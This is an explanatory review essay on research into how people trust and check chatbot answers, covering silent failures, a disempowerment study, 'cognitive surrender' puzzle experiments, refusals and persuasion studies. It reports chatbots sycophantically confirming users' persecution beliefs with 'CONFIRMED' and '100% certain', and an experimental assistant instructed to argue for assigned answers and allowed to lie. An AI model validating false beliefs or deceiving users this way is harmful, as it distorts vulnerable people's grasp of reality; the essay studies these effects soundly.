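Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from the 28.7% whether users questioned them often enough. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that wrote the answers, look for failures in their 100,000 conversations. It found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

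In one type of silent failure, the "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. But the 79% also includes users who left abruptly and answers that missed what the user wanted, so it doesn't measure how many users came away believing something false.

Conversations in which the user sent only one message also inflate the silent share, since those users never had a chance to complain in writing. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share falls to 50%. That is the more useful figure, though it depends on a model's judgment. At the final step, Claude Opus 4.6 worked from short lists of warning signs that three models had compiled, rather than directly from the transcripts. It and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both used these lists, and on 86% when each read the transcripts without them.

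Because the original answers date from 2023 and 2024, Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because the users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

### What people say they do

People describe themselves as more careful than they appear in the transcripts. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said never.

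If 38% of people really checked everything, and everyone asked about the same number of questions, those people alone would check about 38% of answers, and selective checkers would add to that. The 28.7% in the transcripts is compatible with this because people can check outside the chat, and some participants mentioned using Google. But some of those who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying uncritically on summaries. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the users already knew about hallucinations, so the group was probably more cautious than most.

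In other surveys, fewer people reported checking AI output. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which only 27% of Germans said they regularly verified it. The questions differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but people who answered "always" in the first survey probably meant something closer to "usually".

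A quarter of people said they check answers based on how much an error would matter to them, which is a sensible way to ration effort. One trusted ChatGPT completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when the information had to be correct.

Others questioned an answer only if it looked wrong. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. This will catch contradictions and absurdities but miss plausible errors, which most need checking because they don't seem strange. Another participant trusted ChatGPT because they assumed its information came from "valid Google sources".

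### When a chatbot confirms a false belief

Some conversations do more harm than leaving one wrong fact uncorrected. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such conversations among 1.5 million that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

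A transcript seldom shows what someone ends up believing, so Sharma and colleagues rated conversations by their potential to distort the user's beliefs, which they call "reality distortion potential". The ratings are none, mild, moderate and severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and validating a questionable belief counts as moderate. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears they have a rare disease because of generic symptoms. The rating is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

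Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate cases were about 1 in 245 and mild ones about 1 in 60. Even at the low severe rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. In 0.048% of conversations, roughly a tenth of the number rated moderate or severe, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or reporting that they had acted on it. Sharma and colleagues consider the 0.048% figure a lower bound, since people can act on a belief without telling the chatbot.

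The study probably missed most ordinary hallucinations. Its definition of "severe" includes fabricated information, and chatbots surely fabricate something more often than once in 1,300 conversations. The ratings came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the transcripts by reading them. A made-up date that looks right to the user may also look right to that model. For the same reason, the finding that outright fabrication rarely caused distortion isn't very reassuring. The accuracy check was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts a rating of "none" as close enough to "mild".

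The study is better evidence of chatbots agreeing too readily, which a reader can see in a transcript. The most common cause of distortion was sycophantic validation, where Claude endorsed what the user already believed. The next most common was false precision about things Claude could not know, most often what another person was thinking or feeling. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". These users often asked "am I crazy?" and took each reassurance as further proof.

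Users who asked "Am I crazy?" seemed to be asking for a check, but they asked the system that had just agreed with them, and it agreed again. Attempts to test the beliefs against reality were rare, and in most of the groups of conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed, the distortion grew over the exchange. Anthropic stresses that users actively sought these answers and that Claude went along with them rather than steering them.

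Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because users can't mark an answer down for misleading them while they still believe it.

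People who leave ratings are not typical users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs up for the chatbot's sympathy rather than for the false claim. But the pattern held across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

High ratings for misleading answers could become a problem if developers train chatbots to produce whatever users rate highly. Many developers use a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to get Claude to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of harmful answers much. Training on that model's scores would therefore probably not make this problem much worse, but it wouldn't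 fix it either.

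## When people stop saying "I don't know"

An experiment in which only some participants can consult a chatbot can show what people would have believed without its answer, which a transcript can't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 people, who could always leave a question unanswered.

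Their main measure is judgment suspension, the share of a person's responses that contain no attempt at an answer. "I don't know", "I'm not sure", a blank box and random typing all count, but a hedged guess such as "green?" does not. Two of the researchers sorted the responses by hand and agreed on nearly all.

Earlier experiments on "cognitive surrender", the habit of adopting an AI system's answer with little thought, recorded only whether people ended up right or wrong. They didn't separate people who would otherwise have guessed wrong from people who would have said "I don't know". A chatbot's wrong answer leaves someone who would have guessed wrong not much worse off, but someone who would have said "I don't know" may now believe something false and see no reason to look it up.

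### Six questions about films

Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People seldom write about such details online, so a language model tends to guess. The assistant was Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants never saw the model's name.

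Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the assistant's advice to be wrong because good advice makes the results hard to interpret. People who consult an assistant that is usually right have good reason to say "I don't know" less often, so a drop may only mean that the tool works. Better answers can't justify the drop when the assistant is nearly always wrong.

In Study 1a, some of the 314 participants, chosen at random, could send each question to the model. People without the model suspended judgment on 36% of questions, and people with it on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people in Study 1b. This time, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the model had produced earlier. People suspended judgment on 44% of questions without the model and 3% with it.

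The stored answers often contradict one another. When asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the model had variously answered a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. (The right answer is a sea monster or a griffin.) Each participant saw only one of these answers, so they couldn't see the contradiction and take it as a warning. DeepSeek-V3 also gave contradictory answers when asked for Kalai's birthday.

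Study 2, with 812 people, added a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question. Some participants were also paid for accuracy. Among the rest, access to the model cut the rate of suspending judgment from 17% to 1% and the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Confidence rises partly because fewer people answer "I don't know", a response that presumably comes with low confidence. But even if every "I don't know" in the group without AI came with a confidence rating of zero, the average rating for that group's other answers would be only about 36.

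The share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. On balance, 16 of those 34 percentage points replaced "I don't know" and 18 replaced right answers. So the advice caused errors both where people would have said they didn't know and where they knew the answer or could have worked it out.

Press coverage made the result look a little neater than it is. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the fall in suspended judgment from 44% to 3% alongside the rise in confidence from 30 to 76, but these changes come from different studies. In the study that measured confidence, people without AI suspended judgment only 17% of the time, perhaps because having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

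### Paying people to be right

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants stood to gain 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models, with the confidence target t set at 0.5. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

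Study 3, with 843 people, dropped the confidence ratings and reminded the paid participants of the rule at every question. Study 4, with 853 people, was the same except that the advice appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI Overviews do on Google's results pages. The table gives the percentage of each kind of response.

| Study | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI | Wrong: no AI | Wrong: AI |
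|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17.3 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 55.1 | 88.6 |
| 2, payment | 21.1 | 1.8 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 45.5 | 80.9 |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 31.7 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 10.5 | 40.5 | 87.8 |
| 3, payment | 40.7 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 16.0 | 32.4 | 76.2 |
| 4, no payment for accuracy | 34.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 7.2 | 38.4 | 91.6 |
| 4, payment | 39.3 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 14.3 | 33.6 | 78.6 |

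Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. They requested advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. They also got more answers right in all three studies. In Study 4 everyone saw the advice, so the people who did better must have overridden it. The rate at which people with AI suspended judgment rose by about six percentage points in Studies 3 and 4, but hardly at all in Study 2, where participants read the payment rule only once.

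The average participant with AI still would have lost 36 to 39 cents over six questions under the payment rule, compared with 3 to 7 cents for the average participant without it. A participant who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing.

The unrequested advice in Study 4 worked at least as well as advice that people had asked for. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 6%, because one of the 18 stored suggestions, that the turtle is green, was right. The score would have been 11% if the markers had also given credit for "white" in the suggestion that the football team's white-and-red kit was white with dark blue trim. Unpaid participants scored 7%, about what one would expect if nearly all of them copied the suggestions.

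Before Studies 2, 3 and 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI access would weaken this effect because a fluent answer would tempt people to commit themselves anyway. They took the increase in "I don't know" responses that payment caused among people with AI and subtracted the increase among people without it. A clearly negative difference would have supported the prediction, but the differences were −3.4, −2.8 and +1.2 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that payment and AI access act largely independently.

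That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In Study 3, payment more than quadrupled the rate of judgment suspension among people with AI (from 1.7% to 7.8%) and raised it by little more than a quarter among people without AI. Measured as a ratio, payment had more effect on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction. On either measure, a small payment led a few people to decline to answer, but most still answered.

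### How far the result carries over

The six questions are not traps for every model. In July 2026 the researchers put them to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the study's own list of acceptable answers, the first two got five out of six right and Claude got three. All three failed on Monica's vehicle, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT gave her a scooter, Gemini said she had no car of her own, and Claude chose a 2016 Toyota Auris. (A participant who shortened that to "a Toyota" would have got the point.)

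A person who copied ChatGPT-5.5 would therefore have scored 83%, about three times what people managed alone, and copying, which looks foolish in the experiment, would have looked sensible. The fall in accuracy thus results from the choice of questions and model, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate of what AI assistants do in general. The way people behave when an assistant is wrong may carry over to other questions and models. Better models should be wrong less often, but I see no reason in these results to expect people to be warier of them.

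Participants also had no way of knowing that the questions were traps, and most had presumably used chatbots that answer film questions well, so accepting the advice may have been reasonable given what they knew. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Overriding the AI therefore introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one.

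Those figures also show some discernment, because participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this comparison central to its definition of appropriate reliance. The film experiments can't provide it because almost all their advice was wrong, so a person who copied everything would look the same as a discerning person who happened to be fooled by those answers.

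The best reply to this objection is that paid participants in Study 4 got twice as many answers right as unpaid ones, though both saw the same kind of advice. Some people evidently had reasons to doubt the advice that they didn't use unless errors cost them money. A few suggestions contained clues for anyone who had seen the film. One listed Monica Bellucci as the actor who plays Monica, a role actually played by Paola Cortellesi.

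Ten cents a question is a small sum, but over six questions it put 60 cents at stake, more than the basic fee of £0.30 (roughly 40 US cents) for taking part. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger sums, or a threat to someone's health or reputation, would restore more of the missing "I don't know" responses.

No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a film website, so it is also unclear whether the effect is specific to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. But in many studies of advice-taking, people give their own answer before they see the advice, whereas the film participants could read the suggestion before forming a view.

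Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people are willing to answer with less confidence when a fluent answer is at hand. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, that people require as much confidence as before but feel surer. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, and if that confidence was justified, answering was the profitable choice. Like the user who skips checking the passport office's hours, they may have made a sensible decision based on a badly inflated estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

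### When the assistant declines

If an assistant had said "I don't know" to the film questions, people would have had no answer to copy, but they might have been annoyed. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. The questions came from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions.

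One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinations. For the other four groups, refusals such as "I am unable to answer that question" replaced either two or four of the answers. Two of these groups also saw a brief explanation that the system had found too little information or conflicting information.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at about 3.8 for true answers, about 3.0 for hallucinations and 1.2 for unexplained refusals. They rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and of hallucinations at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they recognised that hallucinations were less accurate than true answers.

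"Recognising" is a little strong, since 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale. Participants seem to have thought that many of the hallucinations might well be right, and so had some value. Refusals would probably have scored better if people had known that the alternative was false.

When there were only two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.2 to 1.4, which chance could explain. So a developer can soften an occasional refusal with a short explanation, but that doesn't make up for frequent refusals.

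In this study, participants did not trust an assistant's answers more when it sometimes declined to answer. They rated both its true answers and its hallucinations about as accurate as those of an assistant that never declined. They were right not to trust it more, because half of the answers it did give were still false.

Refusals didn't significantly lower people's overall rating of the assistant either. But people with a strong need for cognitive closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity, rated the assistant that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from hallucinations.

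Users were about 1.8 points more satisfied with a hallucination than with an unexplained refusal, so a model trained on satisfaction with each answer learns to guess. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise also reward guessing. Training on ratings of the whole assistant would encourage guessing less, since refusals barely affected those ratings.

Nahar and colleagues measured what people thought of a refusal, not whether they then looked for the answer elsewhere. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. In the study, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The researchers told one group that the assistant would advise only when its input seemed useful, and for two of the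 middle four decisions it replied "No advice available". On the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice.

The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time if their assistant had sometimes declined to advise them, and 38.2% of the time if it had always advised. For everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think self-rated experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, and that an occasional break leaves them more receptive.

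Accepting more advice helped participants in this experiment because all of it was sound. But the researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, so the assistant's silence was no guide to its reliability. Self-rated experts still became more receptive to its advice. An assistant that declined a few questions just to seem careful might also make them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

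## Accepting wrong answers to reasoning problems

People in the film experiments couldn't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by reasoning, so they had little to set against a wrong suggestion. With a logic puzzle, a reader can often test a proposed answer in a few seconds without looking anything up. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used such puzzles in three experiments with 1,372 people. They analysed 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one question, and called the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender".

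### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question their first thought. In a well-known example, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer that first comes to mind is 100 minutes. The right answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes, however many other machines are running. Shaw and Nave used seven problems of this type, reworded because many people have seen the originals.

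Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 had a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) next to each question and could choose whether to use it. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject, and Shaw says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that people could have talked to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

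People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly, 25 percentage points more than the unaided group, and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, 14 points less (the abstract says 15). People opened the chatbot only slightly more than half the time, and these averages include the questions on which they left it closed.

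Having the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. If we read those ratings as percentages, people working alone overestimated their score by about 20 points, and people with the chatbot by about 26. In Study 3, which asked for a rating after every question, average confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. Confidence was practically the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

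### What the 80% and 73.2% figures count

Constantin's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (2026) reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives the figure as 73.2%. Both figures count cases in which a person opened the chatbot, received a wrong answer, and followed it.

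The first figure, 79.8% before rounding, comes from Study 1 alone. The second pools all three studies and a small extra online sample. It is lower partly because it includes people in Study 3 who earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they were right. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

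Both figures are shares of the questions on which people opened the chatbot, not shares of people. In Study 1, people consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was set to be wrong, including those where they didn't open it (0.528 × 0.798).

Both figures also overstate the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. Someone who had already thought of "100 minutes" before the chatbot gave that answer is still counted as having accepted a wrong answer.

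In Study 1, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, although people opened it on only 52.8% of them. Assuming it had no effect when closed, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points when open (14.3 / 0.528). For every 100 times that people consulted a wrong chatbot, they followed it about 80 times, but only about 27 of those wrong answers replaced a right one, and the other 53 or so would have been wrong anyway.

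The effect is still large. By this estimate, people would have solved about 47 puzzles in 100 alone, but they solved at most 20 after consulting a chatbot that gave wrong answers, a drop of more than half.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. Participants in both studies could use the chatbot on every question except one, which was placed at random and served as the unaided baseline.

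The table gives percentages. The last two columns cover only questions on which people opened the chatbot.

| Group | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot available | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | about 51 | 92.7 | 79.8 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 51.9 | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 49.6 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
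| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 63.3 | 92.2 | 57.7 |

People with a 30-second limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than people without one (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on it more. They do conclude from their pooled analysis that time pressure increased surrender, but that analysis compares accepted wrong answers with *successful* rejections, which became rare because hurried people had less time to find the right answer themselves.

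People with 30 seconds who opened the chatbot on at least two questions scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People with unlimited time scored 46.9% unaided.

Payment and feedback made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice slightly more often. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice widened from about 8 percentage points to 35.

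Without the chatbot's help, the paid group also scored about 22 points higher on the puzzles than the unpaid group, almost exactly the increase in rejections of the chatbot's wrong answers. The simplest explanation is that people with money at stake solved more puzzles and so noticed more of the chatbot's errors, without necessarily becoming more suspicious of it.

Wrong advice still lowered the scores of people who received payment and feedback. With the chatbot set to be wrong, this group scored 45.5%, about 19 points below its unaided score. The unpaid group scored 30.7%, about 12 points below its unaided score. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made people less dependent on the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because the same people received both.

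### Who followed the wrong advice

In the pooled data, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 4.4 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Those odds fell by about half with each standard deviation increase in need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking), and by almost two-thirds with each standard deviation increase in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

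The headline of Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, presents trust as the cause. It may be, but participants rated their trust in the chatbot after doing the puzzles, so some may have rated it higher because they felt it had helped them.

The result for fluid intelligence has a simpler explanation, which is that people who are good at puzzles can see that an answer is wrong, whether or not they are generally wary of chatbots. This result is also less consistent than the one for trust. In Study 2, trust strongly predicted who followed the chatbot's advice, but neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition clearly did.

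### A failure to think, or a reasonable bet

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, but they infer how closely people scrutinized the output from their final answers. Someone who considered the chatbot's explanation for a minute and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the question. The results don't include how long people thought or why they chose their answers.

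Copying the chatbot's answers may have been reasonable. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average score of every group without payment and feedback by 5 to 7 points, because people did so badly alone. Like participants in the film experiments, they also didn't know that researchers had rigged the advice.

Checking may not have been worth the effort either. Suppose a paid participant thinks the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right and expects to catch 60% of its errors by working through the puzzle. Leaving aside the lottery, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 cents. If it takes 20 seconds, that is about $2 an hour, and the unpaid participants would have earned less.

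Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is not inherently irrational, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that when AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Shaw worries that people carry trust from one kind of task to another. Someone who finds a chatbot reliable for writing code may start to rely on it for mental health advice, where its error rate could be very different.

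Study 3 offers the best evidence against the reasonable-bet explanation, because the feedback gave people a chance to discover that the chatbot was unreliable. For a participant who thinks it is right only half the time, the same check is worth 6 cents, or nearly $11 an hour. Participants who copied every answer would have scored only about 50%, while the paid group scored 64.2% unaided. Yet this group followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

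But that average includes the first question, before anyone had seen the chatbot fail, and puzzles that people would have got wrong anyway. Seven questions also give people little chance to learn that an assistant is unreliable, and learning over several conversations is a separate matter. A better test would tell people at the start that the chatbot is wrong half the time. If they still copied answers that they could easily check, their choice would be much harder to call a sensible bet.

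### Offloading and surrender

Psychologists already had the term "cognitive offloading". Evan Risko, who studies it, uses it to mean taking external action to make mental tasks easier, according to Time (2026). This includes writing a shopping list, using a calculator and, it seems, asking a chatbot to solve a puzzle.

Shaw and Nave use "offloading" more narrowly, to mean handing a specific task to a tool while continuing to direct and evaluate the reasoning. They call it "surrender" when the user also hands over the reasoning and adopts the result as their own judgment. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* makes a similar distinction within offloading, dividing it into dependent and autonomous kinds.

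The distinction makes sense if it is about how much of the problem a person hands over. Someone who uses a calculator for 1,347 × 12 and copies down 16,164 has at least worked out that the problem calls for multiplication, while someone who pastes the widget puzzle into a chatbot and copies the reply hasn't worked out anything. A lack of checking can't be the whole difference, because the calculator user hasn't checked the answer either, and few people would call that surrender.

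Shaw and Nave counted a trial as offloading when someone rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle. But that person may have used none of the chatbot's help, and so may not have delegated anything. When the chatbot was right, the measure can't distinguish someone who checked its answer from someone who copied it. The 73.2% and 19.7% figures therefore measure how often people followed wrong advice and how often they successfully rejected it, not how often they surrendered or offloaded in the ordinary sense of those words.

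How much of their thinking people hand over to AI seems to matter for learning. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students who had never had AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot acted as a tutor, giving hints instead of answers, did as well on the exam as students who had used textbooks.

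*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses Shaw and Nave's distinction to explain why students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI. Its researchers say this loss did not occur with calculators or search engines. Lack of practice would explain the loss just as well. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), including Risko, take roughly this view in their review, arguing that specific skills fade when people stop practising them, while basic capacities such as working memory are more resilient.

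Losing even a specific skill could make people easier to mislead. In Study 3, people rejected more wrong answers when they solved more puzzles themselves, and someone who has stopped practising will solve fewer.

### Whether thinking has a third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into two types, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. On the widget puzzle, System 1 supplies "100" and System 2 may correct it. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, artificial cognition, which operates outside the brain and can assist or replace the other two. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they think System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

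The main results can be explained without a third system. People who give any weight to an adviser will do better when the adviser is right and, unless they catch every error, worse when the adviser is wrong. The more often they ask, the more closely their scores will follow the adviser's. The same would be true with a classmate or a printed answer key, and people would presumably feel more confident with those too.

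Like the film experiments, these had no group that received the same answers from a person, so they can't show that AI advice affects people differently from human advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared the two and found that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed their behaviour when money was involved. People may therefore prefer AI advice without acting on it more.

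Shimabukuro (2026), in a critique written with help from the chatbot Claude, makes a similar objection. Shaw and Nave say their theory goes beyond automation bias, the older term for deferring to machines, but Shimabukuro points out that they never show that the two make different predictions. Shaw and Nave answer that automation bias concerns specific errors while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI, but they measured specific errors on seven puzzles.

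Shaw and Nave say they build partly on the "extended mind", the philosophical idea that a notebook or another outside aid can be part of a person's thinking. Shimabukuro is therefore less fair in claiming that they never engage with it.

The two-system model of fast and slow thinking is disputed. De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that some of its critical assumptions are poorly conceived, including the sharp separation between what intuition and deliberation can do. Other researchers have proposed a "System 0", in which AI filters and arranges information before a person starts to think about it. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes this idea as useful but notes that it has not yet been tested directly.

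No independent team seems to have published a direct replication yet, though the basic pattern appeared in all three of Shaw and Nave's studies. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that wrong advice lowered accuracy and raised confidence, using a different model and questions that nobody could solve by reasoning. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of wrong advice than for the theory.

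In one part of their theory that does go beyond ordinary advice-taking, Shaw and Nave suggest that repeated use of AI could retrain people's intuitions, so that their first thoughts change even without a chatbot. Testing this would mean following people for months, but each participant in these experiments answered only seven puzzles in a single session.

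## Whether users notice an assistant that is always wrong

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without payment. In four experiments, people discussed five questions with an assistant. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. If experience corrects overreliance, people should be wary of a bad assistant by the fifth question.

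### Five questions, one assistant

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each. Half were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than chance.

Each participant first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers used those ratings to pick the five questions for discussion. The participant felt very sure of their answers to the first four, two of which were right and two wrong. On the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer.

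The conversations were by text message and could last up to five minutes, though the average in the first experiment was little more than one minute. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was instructed to persuade the person of an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants read that their "advisor" might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

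Persuasion counted as successful if the participant chose the assistant's answer after the conversation. Some people would have switched anyway, because they had only been guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance therefore falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone completely certain.

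### With feedback and without it

The table shows how often, in percent, participants adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. Participants in the groups with feedback saw the right answer after every conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's view of the fifth question | Assistant always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
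| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Yes | Sure, and right | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| 3 | No | Sure, and right | 38 | not tested | 48 |

In Experiment 1, 61% of the people who had just seen the assistant get four out of four questions wrong still accepted its answer to the fifth. Switching at random would have produced about 40%. That group had only 37 people, so the true rate could be quite different. In Experiment 2, where people got no feedback, the assistant's record made no difference.

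In these two experiments, the assistant's fifth answer was right for half the participants, so following it wasn't always a mistake. Experiment 3 used the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded gave up a right one. Feedback cut the always-wrong assistant's success rate from 48% to 21%.

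Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant did better than the helpful one, 48% to 38%. Chance could explain that gap in groups of about 50, so the safest reading is that people treated the two assistants alike.

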